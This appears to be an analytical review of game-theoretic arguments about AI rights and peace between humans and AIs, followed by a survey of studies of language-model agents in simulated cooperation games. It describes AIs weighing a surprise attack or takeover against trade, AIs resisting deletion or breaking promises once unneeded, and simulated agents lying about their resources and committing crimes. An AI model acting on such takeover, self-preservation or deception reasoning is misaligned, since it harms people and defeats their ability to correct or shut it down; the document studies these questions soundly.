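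A continuation probability (δ) of 0.9994 means that the relationship has a 0.06% chance of ending after each round and lasts 1,667 rounds on average. That is about four and a half years if the two sides trade daily and 139 years if they trade monthly.

The value of contracts over a given period matters more than their number. Trading is better than attacking if the yearly value of trade exceeds (1−δ) times the gain from attacking, where δ is now the weight given to the following year. If that weight is 0.95 and an attack is worth 5,000, trade must bring each side at least 250 a year. If there is also a 5% chance each year that trade will end for some other reason, the minimum rises to about 488.

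Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to grow enormously, which would strengthen the incentive to keep the peace. With δ at 0.999, growth of 0.05% per round would raise the value of trade from 3,000 to almost 6,000. However, a successful attacker might also take over a growing economy, which would raise the gain from attacking too.

In one respect, the model is too pessimistic. Each side gets 3,000 in the state of nature if both leave the other alone, but traders in the new game get only the proceeds of trade. If they also kept that 3,000, trade would have to add only 2,000 for peace to match the payoff from an attack. Without discounting, 667 rounds would be enough, and the lowest δ that could sustain peace would fall to 0.9985.

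### If both sides know when trade will end

A more serious problem is that an attacker in the model always ends up with a total of 5,000, whatever it has already earned. A player that has made 1,000 trades has 3,000, so attacking adds only 2,000. After 1,667 trades, an attack would reduce its total. In reality, an AI that had already used computing time for its own goals would keep what it had achieved if it attacked later.

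Suppose attackers keep their past gains and both sides know which round is the last. In that round, attacking a peaceful opponent adds 5,000 and trading adds 3, so both attack and get 1,000 each. In the round before, a player that trades can expect 3 now and 1,000 from the coming war, while a surprise attack would bring 5,000. So both attack in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

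Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end, yet the proof of concept in their appendix has exactly three rounds. Each trade is worth 4 to each player, and a player that attacks a peaceful opponent ends up with a total of 10, whatever it earned earlier. After two trades, each player has 8, so a player ends up with 12 if it trades in the last round and 10 if it attacks. If the attacker kept its 8, it would end up with 18, and cooperation would collapse.

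The main argument still holds after this correction unless one side can foresee the last round. Without a known last round, attacking always adds 5,000 and future trade is always worth 3/(1−δ), so trade can remain an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.9994.

### How much trust peace requires

Trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but mutual attack is still an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein accept. A player that expects an attack does better to fight than to keep trading. The further the value of trade exceeds 5,000, the less trust peace requires.

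If the other side attacks with probability q, attacking is worth 1000q + 5000(1−q). Trading is worth V(1−q), where V is the total value of future trade. The last column of the table shows the highest q at which a player should still choose peace.

| Value of future trade (V) | Trades needed without discounting | δ needed if trade never ends | Highest acceptable chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
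| **5,001** | 1,667 | 0.9994 | 0.1% |
| **6,000** | 2,000 | 0.9995 | 50% |
| **10,000** | 3,334 | 0.9997 | 83% |
| **30,000** | 10,000 | 0.9999 | 96% |

At the 1,667th trade, peace is only just an equilibrium, and each side would choose it only if it were 99.9% sure that the other would too. A player that thinks the other is equally likely to choose peace or war would choose peace only once trade is worth 20% more than a surprise attack.

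Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation is risk-dominant in their model, meaning that it is the better choice when the other side is equally likely to cooperate or attack. That is correct if V is above 6,000. In the three-round example, however, the two choices tie at those odds. Attacking is worth half of 10 plus half of 2, and cooperating is worth half of 12, so both come to 6.

### Early rights as a signal

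Salib and Goldstein think law can help both sides settle on peace. They recommend granting AIs rights before they are powerful enough to be dangerous, so that humanity in effect makes the first move. An AI that later becomes powerful would already have seen people choose trade.

They describe this as a costly signal, an action that a player would take only if it were sincere. People could force a weak AI to work entirely for them, so giving it a share of the proceeds is a sacrifice. Merely promising it future rights would be cheap talk.

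The sacrifice has to be large to be convincing, though. Suppose the AI will trust people if they grant early rights, and that otherwise there will be a war worth 1,000 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 5,000, so people who secretly plan one would gain 4,000 from the AI's misplaced trust. They would grant the rights too, unless doing so meant giving up more than 4,000. People who sincerely expected 10,000 from trade would be willing to give up as much as 9,000. Granting rights could therefore show sincerity, but only if it required a sacrifice of more than 4,000, which exceeds the 3,000 that peace without trade is worth.

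Rights for weak AIs might cost much less than that. Salib and Goldstein even suggest that people could earn more by trading with weak AIs than by dominating them. They argue that granting rights would then still reveal that people benefit from cooperation. But it would show only that people benefit from trade while the AIs are weak, which is little evidence of what people would do once the AIs could threaten them.

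Rights could also be hard to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein reply that if AIs did something frightening, people would probably unite to take their rights away. This makes granting rights early safer for people but less reassuring to AIs, which might lose their rights because of what another AI had done. A rule that only the guilty AI loses its rights would reassure AIs more, if people could be trusted to follow it in a crisis.

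### What people could sell

An AI has a reason to keep trading only if people have something it wants. People own nearly all the computers today, but an AI could buy those once and not need to trade for them again. Trade would continue after that only if human work remained useful to AIs.

Trade under contract could keep peace even if AIs become better than people at every task. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the work herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty even though Betty is slower. Economists call this comparative advantage.

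AIs can copy themselves, so they may never be short of time, but they could still be short of computer chips. Imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. It could control robots to maintain its servers, but that would use chips that could be searching for primes. Hiring people would be better, because people don't need advanced chips to live.

People need energy that an AI could use itself. Suppose a technician's work frees chips worth 10 to the AI, and the AI could use the energy the technician consumes to produce something worth 4. The AI gains 6 by hiring the technician. If energy became so scarce that the same amount was worth 12, the AI would lose 2 by hiring the technician and would do better to take the energy for itself. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal fails in this situation, but they hope that powerful AIs would remove such shortages, for example by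 developing fusion power.

Comparative advantage explains why two parties that respect each other's property would trade, but it doesn't show that trade is worth more than taking the other party's property. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to prefer war, either because it could win while losing almost nothing or because it had no use for human labour. But under their own payoffs, an AI could prefer war without being that powerful. An attack in the state of nature destroys a sixth of everything there is, yet the attacker still does better by attacking if future trade is worth less than 5,000.

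### When the AI is growing stronger

Rights could make the danger worse by giving an AI the money to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein say this would happen only if a moderately powerful AI used its rights to grow until it no longer feared or needed people. They argue that such an AI would have attacked anyway, so at worst its rights would postpone the war.

Postponing the war can still leave people worse off, because they might have won the earlier one. In the model, an immediate war is worth 1,000 to humanity. If a later war would leave humanity with nothing, people benefit from the delay only if they can complete at least 334 trades first. If a surprise attack today would gain them 5,000, they would need at least 1,667 trades.

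People may not know when the AI will reach that point. Suppose that after each trade there is a 0.06% chance that it does and then takes everything. The trades before that are worth 5,000 on average, even if people don't discount the future. At any higher risk, people would do better to launch a surprise attack, and an AI that understood this would have a reason to attack first.

Salib and Goldstein believe trade avoids the Thucydides trap because both sides gain from it. Trade can do this only if the stronger side will still gain from it after the balance of power shifts. Goldstein expects rapid, discontinuous increases in AI capabilities to make bargains between people and AIs less credible, and a sudden jump would leave little time to adjust the terms of trade.

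Limits on AI power are therefore essential to the proposal. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, to reproduce without oversight or to keep their activities private. The law could forbid them to buy weapons or political influence and require them to report how they use their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone.

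People could also make an attack less rewarding. Even an off-switch that worked only some of the time would make attacking riskier for the AI. A system that crippled advanced chip production after an AI takeover would destroy something that AIs need much more than people do. If such measures cut the value of a surprise attack from 5,000 to 4,000, trade would be worth more after 1,334 rounds. If they cut it below 3,000, the AI would prefer peace with a peaceful humanity even without trade. Deterrence could then prevent much of the conflict that the proposal relies on contracts to prevent.

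### Would an AI keep its promises?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people shouldn't make deals with an AI that may become superintelligent, because it would break those deals once it no longer needed people. They make the case in *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In one hypothetical case, a young AI that people could still shut down promises that if they let it grow, it will devote a large share of the universe's resources to a future that people would love. People have to keep their side of the deal first, and by the time the AI has to keep its side, nobody can punish it for refusing.

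People sometimes keep promises even when breaking them would be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is because a simple dislike of cheating was easier for evolution to produce than an instinct to be honest only when reputation is at stake. They see little reason to expect AI training to produce the same dislike. They add that a weaker AI might sincerely mean its promise, but its smarter successor might feel no more bound by it than an adult does by a promise made at age four.

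Humans and an AI might fail to make a deal even when both badly need one. Suppose a reckless competitor is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the young AI. Even if the AI could commit itself to a deal, people couldn't distinguish its commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to paying $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The purchase makes sense only if the car is more than 80% likely to work, and a seller who knows the buyer can't tell whether it works has an incentive to offer a broken one.

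Programs that can read each other's code can solve this problem. The cautious program that searches for a proof of cooperation is one example. Yudkowsky and Soares think that two superintelligences could make deals in a similar way. People couldn't join in, because they would have to understand both the present AI and the one it would become.

The argument is convincing against a single huge deal in which people deliver their side first. It is less convincing against Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which relies on self-interest and breaks trade into small exchanges. An AI that trades one medicine for one block of computing time has a reason to deliver if it wants the next block, even if it has no sense of honour.

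In both accounts, a party may break its agreements once that reason disappears. Yudkowsky and Soares point to European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. In effect, the Europeans had reached the last round of the game. Betrayal isn't inevitable among people. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention treaties that Europeans mostly kept and rulers who generously rewarded foreign supporters, but they attribute such loyalty to human instincts that an AI would probably lack.

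Salib and Goldstein also expect that giving AIs rights would not protect people from an AI that neither fears nor needs them. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether AIs would depend on people long enough for trade to matter. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a rapid rise to superintelligence, whereas Salib and Goldstein think moderately powerful AIs will predominate in the short and medium term.

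*Against Coercion* (2026) offers a reason for even a superintelligent AI to remain loyal. It proposes giving AIs permanent ownership of their own weights (the numbers that determine how they behave) and of the computing resources they need to exist. AIs would then value the legal system because it protected them from one another as well as from people. This might give them a lasting interest in law, but not necessarily in laws that protect people. If superintelligences can make reliable agreements among themselves, they could leave people out of those agreements.

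### Rights that people can take away

A right that the government can cancel may not reassure an AI that fears deletion. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) raise this problem for giving AIs the legal status of corporations, which a state creates and can dissolve. They suggest that corporate-style rights may be enough for economic bargaining, but that life-or-death conflicts may call for the rights of a natural person, which a state can't legally extinguish.

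Critics of AI rights, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, worry that such rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon answer that US law could still allow a mandatory off-switch if it only suspended the AI and preserved its weights and current state. They compare this to quarantine or detention before trial, which restrict a person's freedom to protect the public. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. Alexander and Simon don't propose such rights for today's AIs or recommend building systems that would qualify for them.

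A temporary suspension would also give an AI much less reason to fight than deletion would. Saklakov's patient AI values its whole future at 100 if it faces no risk of shutdown. Deletion would remove all of that value, while a ten-step suspension would remove about 9.6. The AI could easily do worse by attempting a takeover with a substantial chance of failure than by accepting the suspension.

However, the AI would have to believe that people would switch it back on, and it couldn't sue them while it was off. Another AI or a human trustee might be able to sue on its behalf. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an online essay that cites Salib and Goldstein, goes further and proposes eventually giving AIs many of the rights of adult humans, including ownership of themselves. An AI with those rights would have more to lose by attacking, but people would have fewer ways to stop it if it attacked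 anyway.

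## How well simulated agents stand in for real ones

Some researchers use language models in simulated games as cheap substitutes for human participants, while others use them to predict how AI systems will act once companies deploy them. The two uses require different evidence. A model that plays nothing like a person can't replace human participants, but its play may still help predict how AI agents built on it will act.

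### Language models on a human network

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues reran a large human experiment with language models in place of the people. Players were on either a grid of 625, with about four neighbours each, or an irregular network of 604, with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In every round, each player chose to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all their neighbours. Mutual cooperation earned 7 points, defecting against a cooperator earned 10, and any other result earned nothing. In a second version, the neighbours changed every round.

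Nine open models cooperated at very different rates. The researchers continued with a version of Llama 4 because it was closest to the human data, so it matches that data partly because of how they chose it. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of individual players' cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| Setting | People, average | Llama 4, average | People, spread | Llama 4, spread |
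|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid, same neighbours** | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| **Irregular, same neighbours** | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| **Grid, changing neighbours** | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| **Irregular, changing neighbours** | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

The averages for agents and people are within ten points of each other, and cooperation in both groups fell early and then levelled off. But the agents usually differed from one another much less than people did. When their neighbours changed, people cooperated less on both networks. The agents cooperated less on the grid but more on the irregular network, so a prediction based on them would have got the direction of the effect wrong there.

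Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the human results with a much cruder model, in which identical players cooperate at random at the average human rate. They measured how far individual cooperation rates would have to move, on average, to turn one population into the other. On the irregular network with fixed neighbours, the random players were 7.4 points from the human population and the language models were 9.1 points away. The random players were also closer on the grid with changing neighbours, but the language models were closer on the irregular network with changing neighbours. Using the human average gave the random players an advantage, but these are still poor results for a large language model.

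The largest differences were in how players reacted to each other. On the grid with fixed neighbours, the agents' probability of cooperating again after a round of cooperation differed from people's by an average of about 39 percentage points. After a defection, cooperative neighbours had the opposite effect on agents and people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced the 39-point difference to about 25 points.

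### Why a correct average isn't enough

A simulation that matches people's average rate of cooperation but not how individuals behave could badly mislead someone deciding whether to adopt a rule. Suppose that 100 people cooperate 40% of the time overall, and a rule excludes anyone who defects more than five times in ten rounds. If 40 of them always cooperate and 60 never do, the rule removes the 60 defectors, and everyone who remains cooperates. If all 100 cooperate at random 40% of the time, the rule removes about 63 of them by chance, and the rest still cooperate only 40% of the time.

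New partners can have a similar effect. For example, people might cooperate with probability 0.1 + 0.75x, where x is the share of their partners who cooperated in the last round. Among themselves, they would settle at 40% cooperation. Simulated agents that ignore their partners and cooperate 40% of the time would look the same. But if AI agents that always cooperate then made up half of everyone's partners, people's cooperation would rise to 76%, while the simulated agents would stay at 40%.

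Real models do fail in this way. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round in both versions, and Phi's cooperation rose from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% when partners changed. These models are old and the trials were few, but *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) reported the same kind of reversal. People cooperate more on fixed networks than in mixed groups, while language models do the opposite.

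The most favourable evidence comes from *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025), in which a calibrated Llama model reproduced human cooperation across many payoff settings. This is useful for predicting average cooperation in similar games, but the model matched people at the population level, which doesn't show that it would react as they do to a new rule or an unfamiliar partner.

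### A population without free-riders

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that the problem is more basic than calibration. A language model learns to predict text, and nothing that happens in the text benefits or harms it. Cooperation is a problem only for players whose interests can conflict, so Downes and colleagues doubt that a language model can stand in for such a player. They think it may simulate well how conventions or opinions spread, where people mostly pass things on.

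One study tested 540 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four requested materials from a shared stock over eight periods. Afterwards, each agent gave the amount it would take for every possible average request by the others. Between 92% and 100% of the agents with nothing at stake would take less when the others took more. None of the 540 was a free-rider, which would take the maximum regardless of what the others took. In a well-known human experiment, about 30% of people were free-riders.

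The contrast is weaker than it looks. The human figure comes from a public goods game, where players can gain by free-riding. In this simulation, agents always received what they requested, and no agent's request could affect another's result, so there was nothing to free-ride on. All agents in a condition also had identical instructions, and asking 60 copies of one model the same question is closer to asking one person 60 times than to surveying 60 people.

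The agents' play didn't always match their answers either. Claude agents with nothing at stake raised their requests by about 18 units in the final period, yet nearly all gave cooperative answers afterwards.

A third of the agents faced a survival constraint. They started with a reserve of 50, had 20 deducted each period and dropped out if the reserve ran out. To survive, they had to request more than 13.75 units a period on average. Depending on the model, between 22% and 32% of them went bankrupt. The 13 Claude agents that went bankrupt had requested 13.4 units on average.

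Concern for the group can't easily explain this restraint, because under the simulation's rules four agents could each have taken 14 units a period and all survived without emptying the stock. The agents seem to have followed the story of a shared resource in need of restraint and neglected to work out how much they needed to survive. This suggests caution about interpreting restraint as cooperation. It doesn't establish that models lack interests, since poor planning would look the same, and Downes and colleagues accept that their test can't settle the question.

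### The case against another prisoner's dilemma

Results like these raise the question of whether it is worth running such games with language models at all. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, first posted in November 2025, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to help predict what advanced AI agents will do. She gives four reasons:

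- The games are too simple to generalise from, while in complicated ones it is hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability.
- Models react to wording that has nothing to do with the incentives, and they have probably met the classic games in training.
- Current models don't pursue goals consistently, so an agent may cooperate through incompetence and give false reassurance.
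- A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test.

Tilli proposes measuring specific properties of agents instead, such as whether an agent keeps commitments that leave it worse off, how heavily it discounts the future, whether it dislikes others doing well, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would test each property in many different tasks and separately study how it affects the outcome when agents interact. They would then use simulated dilemmas to check whether agents with certain properties cooperate as predicted. A later version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only when an agent interacts with others.

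The argument about incompetence is somewhat weaker now, since the recent models in CoopEval mostly defected in one-shot games, as a competent selfish player would. The other objections still hold, but some apply to property tests too. An agent whose honesty varies from game to game, like those that Shi and colleagues tested, has no single level of trustworthiness to measure. Tilli acknowledges that an agent's properties can vary with who it interacts with, and that the approach may be sensitive to how researchers define the properties.

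### What simple games are good for

The best reason to keep using simple games is that researchers can calculate the right move. When Huynh and colleagues had models play the collective-risk game with scripted partners, they could calculate the most profitable response to each partner exactly. The models found it in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 it was the equal share they usually contributed anyway. With partners who always contributed the maximum, Grok 4.20 added about 16 more units after the pool had reached its target, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite added none. Some of Grok's waste may have been bad arithmetic, since the prompt didn't display the running total. In a realistic simulation of a company or a town, researchers could not be as confident that a contribution was wasted.

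Simple games also let researchers change one thing at a time. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) varies the balance of power, whether agents know when the game will end, and whether they can talk. It varies each separately, so the effects are easier to interpret. In *MINDGAMES* (2026), a contest with 944 submitted agents, rankings were relatively easy to interpret in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one of its cleaner games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) uses a small, complete set of two-player game structures because tests limited to social dilemmas miss failures of coordination.

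A simple game is well suited to showing that an agent ignores its incentives or its partners, but much less suited to showing that an agent is safe. A model that contributes its share even when this helps nobody has a flaw that could matter elsewhere. But a model may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma for many reasons, some of which would disappear in real use.

### Emergence World

Some researchers have instead built simulations as rich as they can. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 actions, from voting to arson. The agents could read live news and had to earn energy to stay alive. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception. Each of four towns ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The simulations lasted 15 days.

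The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the rest come from the paper. A confirmed lie is one the researchers could check against the simulation's records.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
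| **Mixed** | 352 | 3 | 12 |

The press mostly reported a ranking. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, called Claude the safest in the headline. But the town without crimes had the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent with credits left told others that it had none and would shut down. The richer setting has a real advantage over a prisoner's dilemma here, because a prisoner's dilemma gives agents no opportunity to tell such a lie.

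Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and say the general pattern was consistent, but they published figures from only one representative run per town. Without the others, readers can't tell whether 683 crimes is typical or how often Grok's town dies out. Agreement among a few runs is also weak evidence, because if a town had an even chance of collapsing, three runs would still all end the same way a quarter of the time.

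Having ten agents per town doesn't solve this, because they live together and react to one another. In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 114 and 102 recorded violations while a third committed 3, so the model alone doesn't explain the difference. The total is also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, compared with 352 crimes in the company's post.

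The most striking claim is that safe agents can pick up bad habits from others. Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves, but the company's post describes them as adopting intimidation and theft in the mixed town. In the paper, the two Claude agents there committed 3 violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. Grok agents' violation rate changed much more, falling from 4.6% among themselves to 0.4% in the mixed town, but each comparison is between just two runs. Akkil and colleagues say that their observations illustrate what the platform can reveal and are not causal claims about the models. They also mostly used the makers' cheaper models, so the results are weak evidence about stronger ones.

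### Checks for any simulation result

If researchers don't vary the payoffs, an agent's habit can look like a response to incentives. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) makes this point even for cases where the underlying game stays the same. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) compared models' offers in the ultimatum game with their offers in a version where the receiver can't refuse. A strategic player should offer more when the receiver can refuse, but only five of ten models did.

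Rewording the prompt can matter as much as changing the payoffs. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units. Another rewording, which kept every rule, cut Grok's average from 35.1 to 20.6. The other three models' contributions hardly changed. A result from a single prompt therefore can't show whether a model is sensitive to wording.

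A model may also know the game from its training. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two actions green and brown to make the prisoner's dilemma harder to recognise, but a model could still recognise it from the payoffs. Newly generated games are a stricter test. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), accuracy was perfect on textbook games but dropped sharply on new ones.

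Claims about how people behave need to be tested on people, preferably playing under the same rules as the agents. Newer models may not remove that need, since *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) finds that the differences between human and model play have persisted across changes of model and prompt. To test a claim about how people and AI agents treat each other, researchers need to have them play each other, as in Akata, Schulz and colleagues' *Playing repeated games with large language models*. For example, researchers could not have discovered the machine penalty by having language models play each other, because it is a human reaction to machines.
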